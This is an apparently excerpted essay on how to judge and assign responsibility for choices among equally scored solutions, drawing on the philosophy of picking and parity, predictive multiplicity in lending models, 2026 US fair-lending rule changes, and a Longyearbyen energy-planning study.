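When an objective scores several solutions equally, the choice among them may matter a great deal, such as which patient receives a kidney, or hardly at all, such as which of two sound methods a coding agent uses to protect passwords. The scores are tied in both cases, so they can't be used to judge how much the choice matters. Philosophers who study evenly matched options have drawn distinctions that help with this judgment.

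### Picking and choosing

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser reserved "choosing" for taking one option because one prefers it to the others. Someone who is indifferent between the options, but would rather have one than none, can only "pick". Ullmann-Margalit's later essay *Opting* gives the example of taking one sweet from a bowl of identical ones.

In the puzzle of Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey stands exactly halfway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The puzzle makes it seem impossible for a rational agent to pick between equally good options. *Don't Be an Ass* (Champagne, 2015) notes that al-Ghazali had already posed the problem with a man who wants one of two equally appetizing dates.

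The puzzle depends on a rule that is too strict. Suppose eating either bale is worth 10 to the donkey and starving is worth 0. The rule "take the option that beats all the others" selects nothing, because neither bale beats the other. The rule "take any option that nothing else beats" allows either bale and rules out starving. The donkey has a good reason to eat one of the bales, and it can eat the left one without a reason to prefer it to the right one.

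Some philosophers have denied that exact ties occur. Leibniz thought that some reason always inclines the will one way, even if it is too slight to notice. Similarly, someone might argue that one soup can weighs a fraction of a gram more than the next, and that a fully informed shopper would take the heavier one. Champagne replies that telling the shopper about the weight changes the situation instead of explaining it. However precisely the shopper knows the weights, there is a tie once they match or the shopper stops caring about the difference.

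When a program breaks a tie, something definite always settles it, such as the order of a list or a rounding error, but this is a cause of the result and not a reason for it. Similarly, Stone (2011) writes in *The Concept of Picking* that when reasons fail to single out one option, a person has to fall back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. Stone concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. A shopper who chose a can of soup would justify the choice by pointing to something better about that can, while a shopper who picked it only has to show that none of the others was better. A critic of a pick therefore has to find a difference that should have counted.

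Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, lists three situations in which the 1977 paper counts picking as rational. In the first, a person takes one of several identical cans from a shelf. In the second, they open one of two identical-looking doors, one of which has a treasure behind it. In the third, they book a hotel. They could find reasons to prefer one, but comparing them all would take too much time. Which option the person takes makes a difference in the second and third situations but not in the first.

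The retrained classifiers were more like the doors. An engineer who knows only their ordinary test scores has no reason to prefer any copy, although one may work much better in use than another. Unlike the person at the doors, the engineer can run a stress test before deciding. Such checks take effort, as the hotel example shows. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, Sunstein regards ease and simplicity as big advantages of picking, and thinks that even government officials are sometimes right to pick.

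A lottery is a more formal way to settle a tie. Stone (2008), in *On Fair Lotteries*, notes that James Watson and Francis Crick tossed a coin to decide whose name would come first on their DNA paper. According to a review of *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stone's book argues that a lottery's purpose is to keep bad reasons out of a decision. It also keeps out good reasons, so it is appropriate when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones. A fixed tie-breaking rule may not give the same protection. For example, if a program favours the first name in a file, whoever prepares the file can decide who wins.

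### Options on a par

People can also be undecided between options that they don't regard as equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) shows this with a choice of desserts in *Hard Choices*. A diner tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and judges that neither is tastier. The cook then adds whipped cream to the pie. The diner agrees that the cream has improved the pie, but still finds neither dessert tastier.

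If the pie and the sorbet had been equally tasty, any improvement to the pie would have made it the tastier dessert. Adding cream improved the pie but didn't make it tastier than the sorbet, so the two were not equal. Scoring the desserts leads to the same conclusion. If plain pie and sorbet are equally tasty, they need the same score, say 7. If pie with cream and sorbet are also equally tasty, pie with cream gets 7 too. But the diner judged that the cream improved the pie, so pie with cream should score higher than plain pie.

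This small-improvement test shows that neither dessert is better and that they aren't equally good. It doesn't rule out comparing them, and Chang thinks they are comparable. A thimbleful of sorbet, for example, would clearly be worse than a generous slice of pie. Chang says an ordinary bowl and an ordinary slice are "on a par". They give very different kinds of pleasure, but their overall value is similar, and the difference between them doesn't favour either one. Chang believes many hard choices are like this. Someone torn between careers in law and philosophy will probably still be torn if the law firm offers a slightly higher salary.

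A solver that ranks solutions by a single score has no way to represent two plans as on a par. Either one plan scores higher or the two are equal, and any extra weight, however small, breaks a tie. In the US kidney programme, one more day of waiting can break it. Wang (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?*, argues that an agent that combines its objectives into one weighted score can never find two options on a par.

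Treating close scores as tied doesn't solve this. Suppose a program helps someone choose between a flat near work and a flat with a garden, and counts scores within half a point as tied. Both flats score 6.0, then a small cut in rent raises the first to 6.1. The program still counts them as tied, and the person might agree. But it also counts the first flat as tied with the same flat at the higher rent, when anyone would prefer the lower rent.

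Using more than one set of weights works better. The table uses two sets, one where closeness to work counts for 60% of the score and the garden for 40%, and one where these percentages are swapped. The flat near work gets 9 for closeness and 3 for its garden, and the other flat gets 3 for closeness and 9 for its garden. The rent cut adds 0.1.

| Flat | Score if closeness counts 60% | Score if the garden counts 60% |
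|---|---|---|
| Near work | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Near work, slightly lower rent | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| With a garden | 5.4 | 6.6 |

If the program ranks one flat above another only when it scores higher under both sets of weights, neither flat ranks above the other before or after the rent cut, but the first flat ranks higher at the reduced rent than at the original rent. A single score could not reproduce these judgements. The program can now report that the choice is hard, but if it has to return a flat, it still needs a way to choose.

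People also sometimes ignore a small difference that a solver would act on. In the experiment in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, participants decided which of several groups would suffer a significant harm. They sometimes chose to give each group an equal chance of avoiding it rather than secure the slightly better outcome, depending on how much better that outcome was.

### Is parity only ignorance or vagueness?

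A standard objection is that one of the two desserts is tastier and the diner can't tell which. Chang replies that the diner is the authority, within a margin of error, on what tastes better to them right now. If the improvement from the cream might fall within that margin, the cook can add more until the improvement is definite. Nobody has the same authority about which career is better, but Chang argues that a person can still be certain enough for practical purposes that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good.

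This answer is not conclusive, because people may notice smaller differences between similar things than between dissimilar ones. Suppose the true scores are 7.0 for plain pie, 7.3 for pie with cream and 7.4 for sorbet. A diner might notice a gap of 0.3 between two slices that differ only in their cream, but miss any gap smaller than 1 between a pie and a sorbet. This diner would make the judgements in Chang's example even though the sorbet is tastier than either pie.

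Another objection is that "tastier" is vague, like "bald", so there may be no fact about which dessert it applies to. Chang replies that a person could then reasonably settle the matter arbitrarily, which would make the choice easy. This reply appeals to people who feel it would be wrong to choose a career by coin toss. However, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (Reuter and Messerli, 2017) reports experiments that challenge the common philosophical claim that people think it inappropriate to settle hard choices at random. The experiments also raise doubts about how representative experts' intuitions are.

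Whether the indecision comes from parity, ignorance or vagueness, a person who is still undecided after a small improvement to one option was not simply indifferent before it. A tie in the objective's score can therefore hide a leftover choice that the person would want to think about. More information is useful if the problem is ignorance, but it won't resolve a choice between options that are truly on a par.

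*Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) argues that, besides the reasons for each option, there can be a reason to choose instead of picking arbitrarily. This reason may come from the choice itself and not from any of the options. For example, two parents who like the names Anna and Clara equally well may still feel that they ought to decide, and may object if the hospital's computer fills in whichever name comes first in the alphabet.

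### The swap test

These distinctions suggest a test for any choice the objective leaves open. The test is whether anyone affected by the solution would have reason to object if it were swapped for another with the same score. If nobody would, the choice can be left to the search. The test includes everyone affected because a choice that the specifier is indifferent to may matter to other people. Surprise at seeing a different answer is not enough reason to object. There are four main grounds for objecting.

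The specifier may have wanted something that the request left out. Someone who wanted the largest integer from a mixed list has reason to object to a function that returns the largest number, even though it fits the request as written.

The solutions may also affect other people differently. In the kidney exchange with three pairs, switching from one two-transplant plan to the other means that patient 3 gets a kidney and patient 1 doesn't. Each has reason to object to the plan that leaves them out, so the test shows that the choice matters, but it can't show which plan is right.

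A third reason is that solutions with equal scores may behave differently in new conditions. Two copies of the classifier for diabetic eye disease could be interchangeable on familiar photographs but not on those from a new type of camera. If only one copy would detect a patient's disease, that patient has reason to object to the use of the other. Nobody can identify such patients from the ordinary test score, so applying the swap test here requires stress tests or some knowledge of where people will use the model.

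Finally, small differences may add up over many uses. A single company may have no reason to care which of ten equally safe libraries a coding agent installs, but if every company gets the same one, they all share any flaw it has. To detect this, the test has to change the rule that selects the library, for example by spreading the companies across all ten, rather than swap one company's library for another.

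By this test, some differences don't matter. Suppose an engineer swaps two hidden units in a trained network, which changes its weights but not its outputs. The specifier can't prefer one version's outputs to the other's, and no user is better or worse off. This remains true under new conditions or with a million copies. The swap would matter only for a reason unrelated to the network's outputs, such as a plan to average its weights with those of another network.

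Most cases aren't so clear, because someone can usually find a slight reason to object. A shopkeeper on the edge of town, for example, might prefer the walker to take the route along the edge. Consulting people about every walk would be absurd, so the reason has to be strong enough to justify the trouble of choosing. The test also covers only differences between solutions. Exchanging Anna for Clara would pass it, even though the parents object to letting a computer decide.

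### Could the objective have included every reason?

A critic might say that the swap test only reveals badly written objectives. The programmer could have asked for the largest integer, the exchange could have counted days of waiting, and the engineers could have included photographs from more cameras. On this view, solutions that differ in a way that matters were never equally good, and a complete objective would have ranked them.

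This describes many cases well. The programmer wanted an integer all along and needed to add only a word or two. In the prostate-cancer study, clinicians supplied rules that removed some implausible predictions without making the model less accurate. When people already know a reason to object, or could easily discover it by asking, the obvious remedy is to add it to the objective.

But some reasons to object cannot break a tie. Suppose patients 1 and 3 are alike in every respect that could be relevant to a fair policy, including how long they have waited. Each has a strong reason to want the plan that includes them. Including both reasons in the objective adds the same amount to each plan's score, so the plans still tie.

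In other cases, the specifier has no preference to write down until they see the options. Suppose a couple ask an architect for a three-bedroom house within a budget. The architect brings two designs that meet the request equally well. In one, the kitchen faces east, and when the couple see it they realize they would love to eat breakfast in the sun. If the architect had asked beforehand which way the kitchen should face, they might honestly have answered that they didn't mind.

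The critic could reply that the couple had this preference all along and only discovered it. That may be true of a preference for sunlight, but it is less plausible for some larger choices. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can create a new reason by committing to one of them. Someone choosing between philosophy and law may have most reason to become a philosopher after committing to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, while someone else in the same position commits to the security of law. If Chang is right, no questionnaire could have found that reason in advance, because it didn't exist yet.

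Ullmann-Margalit describes a related problem with decisions that change a person's values, such as whether a gifted young person becomes a concert pianist or a mathematician. The person has to decide using their present values, but will live with the result under different ones. Ben-Menahem is less pessimistic about whether people can reason about their deepest commitments, because people often revise them after seeing where they lead. But revising them this way still means learning from an outcome that the person may not have foreseen.

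*When Hard Choices Become Easy* argues that how much reason there is to choose an option can depend on how good the alternatives are. An objective that scores each solution separately can't include such reasons, but one that compares solutions might.

As a last resort, the critic could propose the objective "return whichever solution I would prefer after seeing them all". This describes what the couple want, but the architect can't apply it without showing them designs, and can't draw every possible house. If the architect never draws a kitchen that faces east, the couple may never find out that they wanted one. A person could look through all 70 routes across town, but not the 288 quintillion functions that fit the number puzzle. When a solution set is that large, the search has to select a few solutions to show, and that selection is itself a leftover choice.

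## Whose choice the remaining selection is

Suppose a kidney exchange matches patient 1 with patient 2. If a hospital manager asks why the plan has two transplants and not fewer, the answer is that the objective counts transplants. But if patient 3 asks why the second kidney went to patient 1, the answer is some detail of the solver, because a plan with patient 3 would have met the objective just as well.

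In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton studied questions of the form "why this rather than that?" A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but not why India had one when another country with a drought did not. On Lipton's account, the answer has to be a cause with no counterpart in the alternative. The philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford, and an invitation from Monash explains this only if Oxford didn't invite him too. Similarly, when two plans both meet the objective, meeting it doesn't explain why a search chose one rather than the other.

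Lipton calls this account too simple as it stands, partly because the cases usually differ in more than one way. For example, the street-grid search returned RRRRDDDD rather than its mirror image, DDDDRRRR, because its programmer listed "right" first. It returned RRRRDDDD rather than a zigzag because it uses the same order at every junction. Different people may have made these two decisions, so who made the difference can depend on which alternative the question mentions.

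### Counting the selection in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a way to measure how much selection has taken place. He divides the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved by the number of possible outcomes, then takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. The result is in bits, and each additional bit means that the fraction of outcomes at least as good is half as large.

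If 16 of 1,024 candidates pass a test, the objective reduces the number of candidates by a factor of 64, or 2⁶, and so supplies 6 bits. Yudkowsky's measure counts only those bits, but the same arithmetic also applies to the search. Returning one of the 16 takes four more halvings, so the search supplies 4 bits. The table repeats this calculation for three earlier examples.

| Example | Candidates | Solutions that pass | Bits from the objective | Bits from the search |
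|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test passed by 16 in 1,024 | 1,024 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Routes of eight moves, right or down only | 256 | 70 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| Routes of eight moves in any of four directions | 65,536 | 70 | 9.9 | 6.1 |
| Number puzzle with three examples | 19¹⁹ | 19¹⁶ | 12.7 | 68.0 |
| Kidney exchange with three pairs | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

In the number puzzle, the learner's bias accounts for more than five times as much of the selection as the examples do. But the two rows for the street grid show how much these figures depend on the list of candidates. Both describe the same town and the same 70 routes, yet allowing candidates with moves up and left adds 8 bits to the objective's share. Yudkowsky says that the measure requires a way of counting or weighting the possible outcomes, and that nobody can calculate it exactly for most real problems. One reader objected that the measure seems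 to depend more on the size of the problem than on anything else.

The search's share of the selection can also depend on what counts as a candidate. A network with ten hidden units in a layer has 10!, or about 3.6 million, orderings of those units that all compute the same function. Settling on one ordering adds almost 22 bits to the search's share if the candidates are settings of the weights, but none if they are functions.

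The number of bits in a choice doesn't measure its importance either. Those 22 bits affect nobody, while the single bit in the kidney exchange determines which patient gets a kidney. Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that either saves or destroys the world, which also takes one bit to set.

In the sense that matters to patient 3, a choice belongs to whoever should have to justify it and, if it was a bad one, put it right. There are at least four views about who that is, and neither the explanation nor the count settles which is correct.

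### The specifier, who accepted any passing solution

Anyone who tells a disappointed customer "you got what you asked for" assumes that whatever choice the request left open belongs to the specifier. This position is a reconstruction, but there is a reasonable argument for it. Someone who says that any of the soup cans will do can't complain about the one that arrives, because the specifier could have asked for more, didn't, and usually benefits from the result.

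The argument is weaker when the specifier didn't realize there was anything to add. The person who wanted the largest integer from a mixed list never agreed to get the largest number. A manager who tells an agent to delete "the old one" has a particular branch in mind and has not agreed to lose any other.

Specifiers also can't accept a result on behalf of other people. A kidney exchange may accept either two-transplant plan, but patient 3 didn't set the objective. The exchange's acceptance is a reason to hold it answerable to patient 3, but it doesn't give patient 3 a reason to accept the result. This view is therefore strongest as a reason to hold specifiers responsible for effects on other people, and weakest as a reason to dismiss their own complaints.

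### The specifier, but only for alternatives they knew about

A more lenient view makes specifiers responsible only if they knew about the alternatives or didn't care which solution they got. A version of this view underlies a worry raised by Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They imagine a firm with two models that look the same on all its data. The firm picks one arbitrarily, and data from real applicants later suggest that the other would have discriminated less. They ask whether the firm should be liable for something it could not reasonably have foreseen, and leave the question open.

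This view excuses the person who wanted an integer, but it also rewards people for not checking. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 people involved in US lending, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. One lawyer said that testing a model for discrimination when no law requires it can create legal risk. If lenders are responsible only for what they know, a lender that checks its models is worse off than one that doesn't.

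The obvious fix is to include alternatives the specifier could have found with reasonable effort, but someone then has to decide how much effort is reasonable. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a method that a firm can use, while it is trying models, to estimate how much it could still gain by trying more. The firm can stop when the likely gain is small and keep the estimate as evidence of reasonable effort.

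A firm also shows something about its values when it stops training models. Suppose that training another 100 models would cost $1,000 and probably narrow the gap in approval rates between two groups by half a percentage point. A firm that stops there apparently values that reduction at less than $1,000, and its critics can argue about whether it should value it more.

### Whoever designed the search

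The bias explains why one passing solution came back rather than another, so the choice might belong to whoever built in the bias. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes work by Emily Black and others, who argue that both a model's developers and the organizations that deploy it should test for unequal effects and look for alternatives. Their argument implies that developers and deployers share responsibility for the choice.

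Designers often have the best opportunity to act, because they can change a default once for every user and may be the only people who know it exists. This makes a strong case against the maker of a coding agent that regularly writes exploitable code, because the maker can easily foresee the harm.

The case is weaker for general tools. The programmers of a commercial solver can't know that a particular variable stands for a patient. The people who set the default for Adam's small constant could hardly have predicted which stock forecasts it might affect. It is more reasonable to expect them to document how their software breaks ties and to let users see the alternatives.

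The law may also not cover whoever chooses the model. Black and colleagues point out that US fair-lending laws cover institutions that lend to consumers, but not vendors of credit scores. A vendor therefore has no duty under those laws when it chooses among equally accurate scoring models, even if many lenders then rely on the one it picks.

### Nobody, when accident decided

If a random seed determined which model a lender got, it may seem that nobody chose the model. This position is also a reconstruction, based on Stone's point that a causal process settles what reasons leave open. It is often correct as a description, as at the kidney exchange, where nobody preferred patient 1.

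But people can be responsible for what they leave to accident. If an exchange knows that its solver repeatedly leaves the same pairs unmatched and still doesn't shuffle the input, it has made a decision, even though it never decided against any particular patient. Holding a lottery is also a decision, and one the exchange can defend.

In the example from Laufer and colleagues, the firm happened to deploy the more discriminatory model. Once the new data reveal the difference, keeping that model is a choice. Laufer and colleagues therefore suggest judging the firm's past conduct by the data it had before deployment, but using all the data to decide what it should do next.

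None of these views fits every case. The most defensible rule is probably that a leftover choice belongs to whoever could reasonably have discovered the alternatives and changed the selection. Several people may fit that description, and each can blame the others, which is one reason for a law to specify in advance who is responsible.

### Equally accurate models, different applicants

Lending is a useful example because US law has assigned this responsibility for decades. Suppose two yes-or-no facts divide 100 loan applicants into four groups of 25, and the applicants who will repay are those for whom exactly one fact is true. The lender uses a formula that gives points for each fact and approves everyone who scores above a cutoff. No such formula gets all four groups right. The best ones get three right, and there are four of these, each wrong about a different group.

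All four formulas are 75% accurate. Switching from one to another changes the decision for 50 applicants, and for every applicant, some formulas would approve and others would refuse. This example adapts one in Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, which calls the two measures discrepancy and ambiguity. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that switching to one other near-tied model can change, here 50%. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision at least one near-tied model would change, here 100%.

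Marx and colleagues measured both on real data about whether people would be arrested again. In one dataset, the best simple formula was wrong about a third of the time. Among formulas with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, the discrepancy was 17% and the ambiguity 44%. In a related dataset on violent crime, the choice of formula could change the prediction for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people. Marx and colleagues argue that the people affected should have a say in which formula is used.

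When models are more accurate, fewer decisions can depend on which one is chosen. Marx and colleagues prove that the discrepancy can't exceed twice the best model's error rate plus the tolerance. With a 5% error rate and a tolerance of one percentage point, at most 11% of decisions can change. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that the predictions of similarly accurate models often differed much less than the worst case allows. They suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models assigns. A lender could similarly approve anyone whom at least one of its models would approve, but it would then make more loans, and probably more bad ones.

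Models can also reach the same decisions in different ways. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which draws on work by Black, Raghavan and Barocas, describes two credit-scoring models with identical predictions. Gender influenced one, while the other relied on income and tax history. US law bars lenders from basing credit decisions on gender, so an applicant could have reason to object to the first model even though the second would have made the same decision.

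### The search for a less discriminatory model

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a group without good reason. Laufer and colleagues describe a disparate-impact case in three steps. First, a rejected applicant shows that approval rates differ between groups. The lender then replies that its model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. The applicant can still win by producing an alternative that serves the need equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

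When many models are equally accurate, a less discriminatory one may well exist, but an applicant without the lender's data will struggle to find it. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that the lender should have to search for it. It also warns that accuracy is a less reliable measure than it seems, and that finding a fairer version of a model doesn't justify using it if nobody should use such a model at all.

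Even when two groups repay at different rates, a rule that approves them at equal rates can be more accurate than a lender's current model. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 80 of the men and 60 of the women would repay. A perfect model approves exactly these people, so its approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. Closing the gap requires at least 20 wrong decisions out of 200, so the best rule without a gap is 90% accurate. A lender whose model is 85% accurate therefore can't claim that the difference in repayment makes its gap unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but caution that such a rule can exist even if no reasonable model could learn it.

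Laufer and colleagues prove that finding out whether a less discriminatory rule exists is NP-hard, even for a firm with complete information about the population, so a lender might also object that the search is too hard. However, such a firm can efficiently get very close to the best rule. They also tested a crude search that retrains a model on up to 100 random samples of its data and keeps the version with the smallest gap on separate data. The table shows results on new data for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. Usefulness is the share of correct approvals minus a weighted share of wrong ones.

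| Type of model | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in usefulness | Found the version with the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% of the time |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |

On a smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference. The last column matters for responsibility because a lender that searches honestly will often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues therefore doubt that courts should punish firms for having considered and rejected such a model.

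Most of the lenders' staff whom Black and colleagues interviewed said they use a narrower search, removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A few lenders build thousands of models and choose the fairest one that performs within 1% or 2% of the original. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists other standards for "equally effective", such as falling within the original model's margin of error or beating the lender's previous model.

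Executives usually make the final decision, and many tolerate almost no loss of performance. One interviewee said modellers would treat a change of 0.000001 in a model's AUC as meaningful. Another objected that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but won't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. The size of the solution set therefore depends on who sets the tolerance and their purpose in setting it.

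### US lending rules in late 2026

The people Black and colleagues interviewed said lenders searched mainly because government examiners expected it. One said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". Federal agencies have since withdrawn much of that pressure. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

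Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already told Congress it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. In August, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims.

The rule doesn't settle what the Act prohibits. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact. Disparate-impact liability also remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to block the changes, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. An earlier suit in Washington,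 described by the National Consumer Law Center, asks a court to throw out the rule.

A mortgage lender can therefore still be liable for a model with an avoidable disparity. For a car loan or a credit card, liability depends more on the state and on how the courts rule. The older approach held the lender responsible for the choice among equally good models even if it meant no harm. The federal focus on intent comes closer to holding the lender responsible only when someone knowingly chose to disadvantage a group.

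### Letting residents compare energy plans

Planners can show people the alternatives first, rather than assign the choice to someone afterward. Energy planners often use a program to find the cheapest system that meets demand, but many different systems may cost only slightly more. *Funplex* (2024) describes methods that generate large samples of these systems for people to compare.

Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, tried this in Longyearbyen, an Arctic town on Svalbard that has closed its coal plant and now relies on diesel. They calculated 56,050 workable energy systems. In March 2024, 126 residents, about 5% of the population, used sliders to set investment in wind, solar, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. The screen showed how each change affected cost, emissions and other measures, and the sliders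 allowed only combinations that would meet demand.

Most residents moved well away from the cheapest plan, typically by adding a lot of solar power and hydrogen storage. When asked what they had prioritized, 69% named emissions, 49% named vulnerability to disruption and 47% named the price of electricity. A planner who offered only the cheapest system would have missed much of what residents wanted.

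However, the median resident designed a system that cost 91% more than the cheapest, then said in a questionnaire that a 15% increase would be acceptable. Vågerö and colleagues suggest that the total cost may not have felt real, and that some residents may have expected the Norwegian government, which subsidizes the town, to pay. Most sessions lasted only 5 to 20 minutes. Seeing the alternatives is apparently not enough to make a choice fully informed. The systems were also far from equal in cost, because the sliders allowed plans up to 125% more expensive than the cheapest.

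The strongest objection is that the search and its designers also determine which options are offered. Vågerö and colleagues chose the five sliders based on the town's existing energy plan. Some residents asked for coal or nuclear power, but the researchers had left out coal because of Norway's climate targets and nuclear power because a plant would be too large. Others wanted to reduce demand, which had no slider. All the residents started from the same arbitrary design, which may have influenced their final designs.

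The researchers also decided how to measure vulnerability, weighting dependence on imports at 50% and dependence on weather at 20%. Suppose one system imports 60% of its energy and gets 20% from wind and sun, while another imports 20% and gets 70% from wind and sun. If they are otherwise alike, these two factors add 0.34 to the first system's vulnerability score and 0.24 to the second's, so the second looks safer. With the two weights swapped, the figures are 0.22 and 0.39, and the first looks safer.

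The method of generating alternatives matters too. Some methods described in *Funplex* produce a few very different designs, while others are meant to map every possibility. Even a complete map has to leave out details. For example, Longyearbyen's sliders didn't include batteries, so the model determined how many each system would have.

Vågerö and colleagues propose involving residents earlier to help choose the sliders and measures. The menu would then depend less on the researchers' assumptions, and the requests for coal and lower demand suggest that residents would use the opportunity. But someone still has to decide which residents to invite and when the menu is long enough. The residents' designs also differed widely, so a council that wanted to build one would have to choose among them or find a way to combine them.
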